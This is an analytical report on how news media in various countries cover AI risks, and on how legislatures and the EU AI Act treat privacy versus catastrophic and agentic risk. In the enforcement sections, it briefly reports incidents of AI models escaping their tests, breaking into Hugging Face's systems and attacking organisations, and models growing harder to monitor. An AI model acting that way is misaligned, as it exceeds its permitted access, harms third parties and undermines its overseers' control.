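Comparing a count of TVE's economy stories with a close reading of Fox News cannot show how Spain and the United States differ. To compare countries, researchers have to analyze every country's news the same way. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, three researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam did this for English-language online news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

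### One procedure for six countries

The researchers searched the GDELT Project's index of online news for 40 terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition", from January 2022 to October 2024. After removing press-release sites and aggregators, they had 178,172 links. They could retrieve the text of only 31,252 articles, because the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

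GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then picked out articles that described an effect of AI on people or society and summarised each harmful effect in a sentence. It sorted these harms into seven categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles, or about three per article. The researchers labelled 300 harms themselves as a check. GPT-4o scored 0.90 against their labels on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false cases and has a maximum of 1.

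These are the percentages of harm-reporting articles in each country that mentioned each kind of harm:

| | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
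| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| **Number of articles** | **7,983** | **2,114** | **1,255** | **561** | **266** | **206** |

The columns add up to more than 100 because one article can report several kinds of harm. Jobs, inequality and the environment come first in the United States and South Africa, while misuse comes first in the other four countries. The researchers suggest that South Africa's result may reflect the importance of social justice there. But 72 per cent of the South African articles came from one website, the *Daily Maverick*, and 71 per cent of the Israeli ones from the *Jerusalem Post*, so either country's figures could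 reflect one newsroom more than the country as a whole.

### Is privacy the exception?

The researchers used a chi-square test to check whether the differences between countries were larger than chance would produce. Across all six countries, 14.9 per cent of the articles reported a privacy or security harm. If the country made no difference, about 40 of Israel's 266 articles should have reported one, but 50 did. The test squares each such gap, divides it by the expected number, and adds up the results for all the countries. A large total would be unlikely if the differences were due to chance alone.

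Coverage differed between countries in every category except privacy and security, using the usual threshold for statistical significance, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in 20. For socioeconomic harms, the total was 54.8, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. For privacy, the study's counts give a total of about 7.2, which chance would produce about one time in five.

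This is the study's most relevant result for the claim that some countries' news is centred on privacy, but it needs three qualifications. The first is that privacy was less exceptional than it looks, because two other kinds of harm may not have varied between countries either. If there were no real differences between countries, chance alone would produce a result as strong as the one for human-computer interaction about one time in 21, and as strong as the one for misinformation about one time in 38. Both pass the usual threshold of one in 20, but across seven tests there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that at least one will pass by luck. A common correction for this lowers the threshold to about one in 140, which neither category meets. The other four kinds of harm clearly varied between countries.

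The categories also split up what most people would call privacy. "Privacy and security" covers leaked or inferred personal data and attacks on AI systems, but surveillance falls under misuse, along with disinformation and scams. A British article about police cameras could therefore count towards misuse, a category in which the countries did differ.

Finally, the percentages leave out articles that reported no harm. The same team's larger study makes it possible to put them back in. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, list the number of articles collected from each of 27 countries. The figures for the original six add up to exactly 31,252, so these are evidently the same articles. Comparing the two lists gives the share of each country's articles that reported any harm, and the share that reported a privacy or security harm:

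| | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles collected | 18,399 | 4,846 | 4,957 | 1,193 | 1,373 | 484 |
| Reported any harm | 43% | 44% | 25% | 47% | 19% | 43% |
| Reported a privacy or security harm | 6.3% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

Measured this way, privacy coverage differs between countries by far more than chance would explain. Indian and Israeli articles mentioned privacy harms less often because they mentioned harms of any kind less often. When journalists did report a harm, it was about as likely to involve privacy in India as in the UK.

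India's low figure fits Carma's description of it as a pro-AI market. Israel's figure may be partly due to the search terms, which included "weapons system". During a war, that phrase would match many articles that have little to do with AI.

### Where catastrophic and agentic risks ended up

A story about human extinction would probably fall under AI system safety, failures and limitations. This category covers AI that pursues its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities, systems that are unreliable or hard to explain, and AI welfare. An article about a self-driving car that failed in heavy rain would count the same as one about losing control of civilisation. The gap between Israel's 21.4 per cent and Australia's 14.4 per cent could reflect a real difference in attention to catastrophe, or only a difference in how often the two countries' journalists wrote about unreliable systems.

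Other catastrophic risks belong to other categories. A terrorist's use of AI to make a biological weapon counts as misuse, as does student plagiarism. A race between companies that leads them to release unsafe systems falls under socioeconomic harms. The researchers gave GPT-4o definitions of these narrower risks but published percentages only for the seven broad categories.

Agentic risk has no category of its own. A story about an agent that wiped a company's records by mistake would count as system failure, one about a thief who used an agent to empty bank accounts as misuse, and one about a user who trusted an agent with too many decisions as human-computer interaction. The collection also ended in October 2024, before the agent accidents that Chinese state media reported in 2026.

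### Left and right in the United States

The researchers also compared 69 websites in the American sample by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets reported socioeconomic harms in 25.7 per cent of their articles, against 36.7 per cent for left-leaning outlets and 40.2 per cent for right-centre ones. They reported misuse more often than left-leaning outlets (43.1 per cent against 36.2), and also discrimination (36.1 against 24.9). Their figure for discrimination is ten points higher than that of any of the six countries as a whole.

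Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets meant different things by these harms. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour and about chatbots that favoured the left. In coverage of misuse, left-leaning outlets feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories, while right-leaning outlets feared that the government would make it "woke". Coding these articles only by category would make the outlets appear to share a concern.

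Left- and right-leaning outlets also described AI safety failures differently, though without the same partisan language. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about the systems' shortcomings, such as ChatGPT's lack of a moral compass and its easily broken safeguards. Right-leaning outlets focused on what AI might become able to do, including wiping out humanity or escaping human control.

The six-country study supports this contrast with quotations rather than counts. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, 9.1 per cent of harm-reporting articles in right-leaning outlets dealt with existential risk, compared with 6.8 per cent in left-leaning outlets.

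This is almost the reverse of the coverage in September 2026, when ABC and NBC led with extinction warnings and Fox hosts played them down. The articles were published before Donald Trump returned to office and dismissed the danger as a hoax, so the parties' positions may have changed. The outlets also differ, as the right-leaning group consists mostly of commentary sites such as Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, while Fox Business's website is in the right-centre group. NewsBusters supplied about a quarter of the right-leaning articles, and its focus on media bias probably explains some of the stories about AI recommending left-leaning news sources.

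The sorting by country was imperfect too. Singapore's CNA and Britain's *Economist* are listed among the American outlets and account for almost a third of the articles in the "least biased" group.

Privacy coverage differed significantly by political leaning but not by country. An American reader could see a bigger change in the harms reported by switching websites than by switching to a foreign newspaper.

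### Twenty-seven countries and a separate count of extinction

The 27-country study is better suited to examining catastrophic risk because it has a separate category for existential risk, which includes human extinction, loss of control, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests. Allaham and colleagues found 47,731 harms in 16,312 of 42,853 articles. They used a different classification, based on government and company policies, and added new categories as they read.

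| Kind of harm | Share of harm-reporting articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as economic harm and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Privacy alone appeared in 13.6 per cent of these articles, nearly twice the figure for existential risk. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of all the articles collected, including those that reported no harm.

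The order was much the same in every region. Existential risk was most prominent in Europe (9.0 per cent) and the Middle East, less so in North America (6.7 per cent), and least in Africa. But Britain and Ireland supplied 87 per cent of the European articles collected, while Germany supplied 253 articles, France 217 and Italy 26. These figures are not evidence that continental Europeans read more about extinction than Americans do. Israel supplied 92 per cent of the Middle Eastern articles.

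Some of the percentages are close to meaningless because they appear to come from very small samples. Among right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, 23.1 per cent of articles dealt with existential risk, the highest share anywhere, but three articles out of 13 would produce that figure.

The team's instructions to GPT-4o also mistakenly define "existential threats" in terms of unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency, almost word for word as they define ethical problems. The model seems to have relied on the category's name instead. In a test on 1,060 harms that two of the researchers had labelled, it identified 95 per cent of the existential ones. But a quarter of the harms it labelled existential were something else, so the 7.2 per cent figure is probably too high.

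The classification also had a category that included unsafe autonomous operations, which is close to agentic risk. GPT-4o caught only 49 per cent of the harms in the broader group that contained it, system and operational risks, and the team left the whole group out of the results. Regions can therefore be compared, with caution, on existential risk but still not on agentic risk.

Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared the frames, sentiment and trends in AI news across 12 countries in richer and poorer parts of the world. They studied AI news in general rather than focusing on risks, so their results are less useful for comparing fears. Like most such studies, theirs found a sharp rise in coverage.

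### Four newspapers in the European Union

None of the six countries in the first comparison belongs to the European Union, and the 27-country study has little from the continent. González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, compared one newspaper each from France, Spain, Portugal and Belgium, in the original languages. They read all 290 articles that mentioned AI in January 2024 and found 271 statements about risk, which they sorted into 14 categories. These are four of them, as percentages of each newspaper's risk statements:

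| | *Le Figaro* (France) | *El País* (Spain) | *Público* (Portugal) | *Le Soir* (Belgium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | 42 | 25 | 16 | 10 |
| Taking content without permission | 10 | 11 | 24 | 10 |
| General disarray and uncertainty | 2 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| Loss of privacy and security | 10 | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Privacy was not the leading risk in any of the four countries, although all of them apply the same EU data-protection law. The category "general disarray and uncertainty" covers threats to human survival, the speed of change and inadequate regulation, so *El País* may have written about extinction more often than *Le Figaro*, or it may have been more uneasy in general.

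The newspapers also quoted different people. Politicians voiced 17 per cent of the risks in *Le Figaro* and none in *Le Soir*, where researchers and other experts voiced 38 per cent. *Público* quoted no representatives of technology companies about risk. A newspaper that relies on politicians will presumably report more about elections and manipulation, while one that relies on academics may report a wider range of problems.

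González-Arias and López-García conclude that national context significantly influences how the press presents AI risk. They studied only one newspaper per country, so their evidence cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the newspaper. *Le Figaro* is conservative and the other three lean left, so the French results might have been very different with *Le Monde*. The month studied also matters, because American publishers had just begun accusing OpenAI of using their work without permission, which helps to explain *Público*'s interest in content. Each newspaper had only about 70 risk statements on average, so 10 per cent is roughly seven statements.

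### Anxious headlines

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) compares 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers, one national and one regional in each of Britain, Spain, France, Germany and the United States. The headlines cover the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch.

The "AI anxiety" score combines nine features of each headline into a number from 0 to 10. A headline scores higher if, for example, AI is the subject of the sentence and does something human, if the headline asks a question or speculates about the future, or if it names no particular person or place. "Will AI take over?" would score higher than "Vigo hospital tests software for reading scans". The score measures how far a headline presents AI as an independent and mysterious force, which is related to fear-centred framing but not the same, so a headline promising that AI will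 soon cure cancer could also score highly.

The *Manchester Evening News*, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* had the highest scores, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Le Monde* and *La Voz de Galicia* the lowest. English-language headlines may be more sensational, but some of the gap could come from translation, because Sanguinetti and Palomo put the other headlines through Google Translate. The nine features were also rather inconsistent with one another. Their reliability score was 0.587, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

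After ChatGPT's launch, the number of headlines rose fivefold. Average anxiety rose by 10.6 per cent overall, but it fell by 6.8 per cent in national newspapers and rose by 61.4 per cent in regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms with little experience of AI were less prepared for the rush.

The regional rise is larger than the increases reported for four of the five regional papers, which range from 16 to 59 per cent. Part of it probably comes from a change in the mix of headlines. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the calmest headlines, published about twice as many as before, while the *Manchester Evening News*, which had the most anxious, published 27 times as many. A national average that pools outlets can change in the same way even if no newsroom changes how it writes.

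### Where the comparisons agree

The six-country and 27-country studies share most of their articles, so their agreement is little stronger evidence than a single finding. The European and headline studies are separate evidence, and several results recur across the studies despite their different categories. Economic harm and deception are prominent almost everywhere. Privacy gets moderate coverage, at 14 to 19 per cent of harm-reporting articles in the six countries and 4 to 12 per cent of risk statements in the four European newspapers. Extinction is a small part of the coverage in the one study that counted it separately.

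The British results are also consistent with each other. "Europe" was a leading region for coverage of existential risk, and most of its articles were British or Irish. The two newspapers with the most anxious headlines were British. Be Broadcast described British radio and television as alarmist, although neither of the other two results measures exactly what the firm meant by that word.

Coverage can be generally positive and still raise alarm about particular risks. About 60 per cent of the articles collected in the six countries reported no harm. Middle East AI News reports that 57 per cent of AI coverage worldwide was positive in Carma's 2025 data. Positive emotion also remained more common than negative in the headlines Sanguinetti and Palomo studied after ChatGPT's launch, though the gap narrowed. By contrast, the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes coverage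 in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* as more critical than researchers had assumed.

### English, paywalls and websites

The two largest comparisons used only English-language articles, so they leave out most of what people read in India, Israel or Germany and may not reflect the concerns of the press worldwide. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) found clear differences between 836 articles in English from four countries and 826 in Spanish from Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain. Surveillance, including facial recognition and data collection by technology companies, was much more prominent in English. The Spanish articles gave more attention to job losses, education and European regulation, and the rivalry between the United States and China formed a distinct topic only in English.

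Paywalls also distort the comparison. The six-country team could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles on its filtered list. Newspapers that depend on subscriptions are more likely to be missing, and they may well cover technology in more depth. If one country's serious press charges readers and another's is free, the results will partly reflect that difference in business model.

The six-country sample includes broadcasters' websites. CNBC, Fox Business, NBC News, NPR and CNN supplied 1,222 of the 7,983 American articles, the television channel NDTV 371 of the 1,255 Indian ones, and the public broadcaster ABC 129 of the 561 Australian ones. In Britain, four newspaper sites, led by the *Guardian*, supplied 72 per cent of the articles. The researchers did not publish separate percentages for broadcasters, though their data would allow it. Those percentages would still describe web articles,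 which have room for risks that a bulletin would leave out.

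## Which AI risks do governments act on?

Researchers need a measure of regulatory emphasis before they can test whether news coverage influences it. They can count speeches, read national strategies, list binding duties, follow enforcement, or compare budgets and staff. These measures can give different results for the same country. Suppose a country has one law on personal data and one on catastrophic AI risk. Its privacy regulator employs 400 people and its AI safety unit 20, but last year its ministers gave 30 speeches about an AI catastrophe and 10 about privacy. The country treats the two risks equally by number of laws, favours privacy twenty to one by staff, and favours catastrophe three to one by speeches.

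### What legislators say

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. It combines software analysis of speech transcripts with closer reading. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. American legislators stressed defence, Singapore's linked AI to economic innovation and workforce development, and the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss legislators said relatively little about AI and mostly discussed its regulation.

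None of these priorities matches data protection or catastrophic risk. A speech about defence might concern autonomous weapons, competition with China or an AI-designed pathogen. "Ethical governance" could include privacy, discrimination and perhaps control over advanced systems. The study is good evidence that American and European legislators talk about AI differently, but not that the Europeans worry about privacy and ignore catastrophic risk.

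The Swiss result also depends on what researchers count. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Federal Assembly of Switzerland embeds trust at the heart of technology* (2026) reports that the Assembly has handled over 500 parliamentary initiatives on AI. This may still be consistent with limited engagement, because the Assembly deals with several thousand items of business a year, the total covers a period extending past the end of the study, and some initiatives may never have led to a debate.

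*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers many more countries but a narrower subject, AI and work. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The sample includes Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, but not China, South Korea or the European Parliament. A multilingual list of terms for AI, automation and algorithms was used to find 19,411 speeches, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 5,317 of these that connected the technology to work. The model's judgments of which speeches were relevant closely matched a human coder's, with a kappa of 0.947 on 538 speeches. Kappa was 0.679 on 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty and checked by a second coder.

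The share of parliamentary speeches using the listed terms rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026, when about a third of them concerned work. The share about AI is probably lower, because the list was deliberately broad.

Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2 per cent involved support for adoption and investment, 21.8 per cent regulation or restriction, 20.6 per cent training and 2.3 per cent compensation for workers. Speakers in Germany, Canada, Taiwan and the United States leaned strongly towards presenting AI as an opportunity, while those in countries including Spain, Belgium, Italy and Chile more often presented it as a threat. Germany, Spain, Belgium and Italy are all EU members with the same AI law, so the tone of a national parliament does not always reflect the rules that apply there.

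Speeches also mix the views of people who decide policy with those of people who oppose it. Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and to favour adoption, while opposition parties leaned towards threat and regulation, even after controlling for party family, country and year. A parliament with a vocal opposition can therefore sound more worried about AI than its government is.

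Hand coding gives a different picture of Germany. Goldmann, in *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, coded about 1,400 narratives in 18 documents from the European Parliament and 25 from the German Bundestag. In the preliminary findings, both parliaments relied mostly on "stories of control", which present a problem as manageable through policy. The next most common type in the European Parliament was a story of things improving, while in the Bundestag it was a story of things getting worse. The other study found the Bundestag optimistic, but both findings could be right, since Goldmann's documents cover AI in general and end in 2024.

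Goldmann also worked with Sandra Plümer on a study of the European Parliament alone. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the German research institute CAIS, reports that they found largely unchanged narratives from 2020 to 2024, even after ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the steep rise that Suter and colleagues found, since the Parliament could talk about AI far more often while describing it in much the same way.

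### What governments put in writing

Strategies and laws are firmer evidence than speeches, because officials had to agree on a text. CNTI's *Journalism’s New Frontier*, a report by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, examines 188 AI strategies, laws, bills and policies dated between January 2022 and June 2025. They cover more than 99 countries. CNTI recorded which of seven topics each document addressed:

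| Topic | Documents | Share of 188 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and accountability | 124 | 66% |
| Data protection and privacy | 107 | 57% |
| Algorithmic discrimination and bias | 92 | 49% |
| Public information and awareness about AI | 76 | 40% |
| Manipulated or synthetic content | 64 | 34% |
| Intellectual property and copyright | 49 | 26% |
| Freedom of speech and expression | 19 | 10% |

Data protection is a common concern, but the table can't show whether governments neglect catastrophic risk, because CNTI chose topics that matter to journalism and loss of control was not one of them. Some of the 188 documents may well discuss it, but a researcher would have to reread them to find out.

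A mention in these documents can also mean very little. A sentence about privacy in a draft strategy counts the same as an enforceable duty in a statute. CNTI partly reduced this problem by giving binding bills priority over strategies where a country had both. IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* is looser still, recording activity in 68 countries that includes reports, inquiries and working groups.

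Only 8 of the 29 North American documents (28 per cent) addressed data protection, compared with 99 of the 159 from everywhere else (62 per cent). Part of the difference may come from the sample, because there were too many American bills for CNTI to review them all, so it picked a selection to show a range of approaches. CNTI also notes that older privacy laws may protect people even where a new AI document does not mention those laws. Conversely, a government may mention privacy in an AI strategy simply because it already has a privacy law to refer to.

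### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is useful for testing the claim about neglect because it contains rules on surveillance and individual rights as well as rules on catastrophic risk. Its duties begin at different times, and a 2026 amendment moved some of the dates. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July, and according to the National Law Review it took effect on 27 July. This is how the main rules stood in early December 2026:

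| Rule | Who must comply | Main enforcer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bans, including social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public | Anyone supplying or using such systems | AI Office or national authorities, depending on the system | Banned since February 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | Anyone supplying or using such systems | AI Office or national authorities | 2 December 2026 |
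| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Providers and users of these systems | AI Office or national authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Technical documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models | AI Office | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Providers of the most capable models | AI Office | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
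| Safeguards for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | Providers and users | Mostly national authorities | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Safeguards for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Providers and users | Mostly national authorities | Postponed to August 2028 |

The EU's AI bans mostly limit what companies and officials may do to individuals. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, and six of them concern scoring, profiling or identifying people. These include bans on predicting who will commit a crime and on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. None concerns loss of control, so someone who looked only at the bans would conclude that the EU cares about surveillance and not about catastrophe.

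The Act, however, also places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition, which covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of what providers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities.

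This EU rule imposes a binding duty on catastrophic risk, but it also covers lesser harms such as manipulation. It includes threats to fundamental rights, which in the EU include privacy. Sorting EU rules into privacy and catastrophe categories therefore takes some judgement, as does sorting news stories.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Providers therefore cannot avoid the duties that come with systemic risk simply by calling their model safe. The threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission treats a language model as general-purpose. Training computation is easy to measure but only a rough sign of danger, and the Commission is reviewing the systemic-risk threshold.

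The amendment left the duties on the most capable models in force, but many of the rules it delayed would protect people from harmful decisions about jobs, education and credit. It also widened the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That relaxes privacy law a little to help fight discrimination. But the amendment also added the ban on sexual deepfakes, which protects people's privacy and dignity, and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

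### From written duties to enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers by demanding documents, examining models, ordering changes and imposing fines. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

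The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the unit. The AI companies the unit oversees are rich and release new models every few months. A small team can still make a difference if it has the right to see the companies' internal documents. Comparing the unit fairly with data-protection enforcement would require staff figures for the privacy regulators of all 27 member states.

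Enforcement started quickly and at first covered more than safety. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that many of the requests concerned copyright. The same requests could therefore count as action on catastrophic risk or as help for publishers and artists.

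By autumn, the Commission was also asking about runaway AI agents. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

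In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described the EU as "investigating". A researcher who counted investigations from press reports would have recorded two before the Commission had formally opened any.

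The Future of Life Institute, which publishes Uuk's newsletter, campaigns for stronger rules on advanced AI, so its choice of stories probably favours that cause. The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which safety groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They say the EU needs the capacity to check, for example, how much computation a company used. If they are right, the EU emphasises catastrophic risk more in law than in practice.

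National enforcement is behind schedule too. According to a European Parliament research service briefing cited by Yicai, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, which protect individuals, while the AI Office oversees the most capable models. The EU may therefore be better prepared to question OpenAI about a loss of control than to check a small firm's recruitment software.

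### Does the law reach agents?

The July break-in is the kind of event a law on agentic risk should cover, but it happened during a test, and the AI Act exempts research. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt whether the Act covers models that escape before release. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. Whether this works will determine how well the Act protects against AI systems that cause harm before customers use them.

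Once a model is on the market, its provider's duties cover agents built on it, at least for large-scale harm. The Commission says general-purpose models can be used in agents, and that the rules address AI acting outside human control. A smaller accident, such as an agent booking the wrong flights for one customer, would hardly be a systemic risk, and any compensation would probably depend on consumer or contract law.

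So far, the EU's official work has dealt less with AI agents than with data protection or catastrophe. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial groups, discussed working on AI companions or AI agents at its November 2026 meeting. Such discussions do not yet bind anyone, so counting them as regulatory emphasis would overstate how much the EU regulates agents.

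### Warnings, bills and guidelines outside the EU

Official concern takes many forms, and treating them as equivalent would make countries look more alike than they are. These examples from the other countries concern different risks and have very different legal force:

| Place | Official act | Kind of act | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Take It Down Act, 2025 | Federal law | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes |
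| United States | Bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Proposal | A moratorium on new AI data centres |
| United Kingdom | Provisional decision about the company behind Snapchat | Enforcement | Data protection in an AI chatbot |
| United Kingdom | AI safety summit, 2023 | Diplomacy | Dangers of advanced AI |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI | Binding rules | Among other things, intellectual property |
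| China | *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Official warning | Threat to human survival |
| South Korea | Guidelines on generative AI | Guidance | Privacy among several risks |
| Japan | Copyright rules on AI training | Law | Broad permission to use protected works |
| Singapore | Economic and workforce strategy | Strategy | Wider use of AI |

Each country has rules that aren't in the table, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. If a researcher counted only warnings, the *Qiushi* essay would make China look more concerned about catastrophe than a country whose leaders had said less but passed a safety law. An essay in the Party's theory journal is an important sign of what officials consider acceptable to say, but it doesn't require any company to test a model.

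The British examples fit the claim about neglect. A regulator used existing data-protection powers on a particular company, while the summit produced a demonstration and a discussion. But two examples are not enough to characterise a country, and a summit can lead to testing and cooperation that later become policy. The American bill shows that proposals may not match the categories at all. Opponents of data centres have cited electricity bills, surveillance and existential risk, so support for the moratorium cannot count as support for catastrophic-risk rules alone.

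Singapore is more consistent. Suter and colleagues found that its legislators linked AI to innovation and the workforce, and Chueri and Törnberg describe AI adoption as central to its economic strategy. Neither finding shows how strictly Singapore polices personal data, since a government can promote a technology while regulating its users closely.

Governments also act on AI risk through diplomacy, which a count of domestic laws would miss. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections, partly through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of an international problem.

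### How large is the gap?

The claim that governments police data protection closely and neglect catastrophic risk is partly true of the EU, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The gap is smallest in written law, because the EU has binding duties on both. It is wider in the number of organisations affected, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to organisations of all kinds that handle personal data, while the systemic-risk duties apply only to the few companies that provide the most capable models. This difference is weak evidence of neglect, since most organisations that handle personal data do not train frontier models.

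The GDPR and the EU's AI Act differ most in their enforcement history. The GDPR is several years older than ChatGPT, so Italy's data-protection regulator could use it against ChatGPT without waiting for an AI law. The AI Office has had its powers over general-purpose models only since August. Comparing all the fines imposed under the two laws would therefore mostly reflect the difference in their ages.

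Old laws keep generating cases after politicians have moved on to other issues, so a large number of cases doesn't necessarily show current political attention. CNTI's analysts also see the influence of older issues in new documents. They say the prominence of data privacy is unsurprising after a decade as a major issue in technology policy, and that at least four in five people in the world now live under a national privacy law. An AI strategy can repeat an established privacy principle with little political difficulty, whereas a rule on loss of control requires officials to decide what to test and when to stop a release.

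One way to separate age from attention is to count only a government's recent actions. In the second half of 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's protections for individuals, began enforcing its duties on the most capable models and questioned two companies about agents that had escaped their tests. These actions suggest that the EU was not neglecting catastrophic or agentic risk. But they leave out the routine work of national privacy regulators, who may have handled far more cases in the same months. To compare attention fairly, researchers would need to count both kinds of enforcement over the same period and record staff time as well as cases, because investigating one frontier developer could take more work than handling a hundred complaints about marketing emails.

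The claim also assumes that governments everywhere prioritize data protection. That is doubtful for North America, where CNTI found that most of the AI documents did not mention it.

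## Does coverage change what the public and legislators want?

If one channel's viewers worry more about AI than another's, that is weak evidence that its coverage worried them, because people who already worry may prefer that channel. The problem is worse for American cable, because party loyalty affects both what people watch and what they think of regulation.

Surveying an audience before and after an event gives only limited evidence of how coverage changes opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event on AI and existential risk, which included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Those who knew least about the subject tended to move most, so a general audience might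 move further. But this audience chose to attend, and few members of the public would start with an estimate as high as 50 per cent.

Experiments avoid the problem by randomly assigning who sees which message. Television researchers have also used chance differences in which channels a town could get. *Media Slant and Public Policy Views* (Djourelova, Durante and colleagues, 2024) draws on research into cable news and elections, some of which compared towns where cable companies already offered Fox News with towns where they did not. The paper's own subjects include climate change, immigration and gun control. Nobody seems to have found a similar comparison for AI, and by the time ChatGPT appeared almost every cable customer could get Fox.

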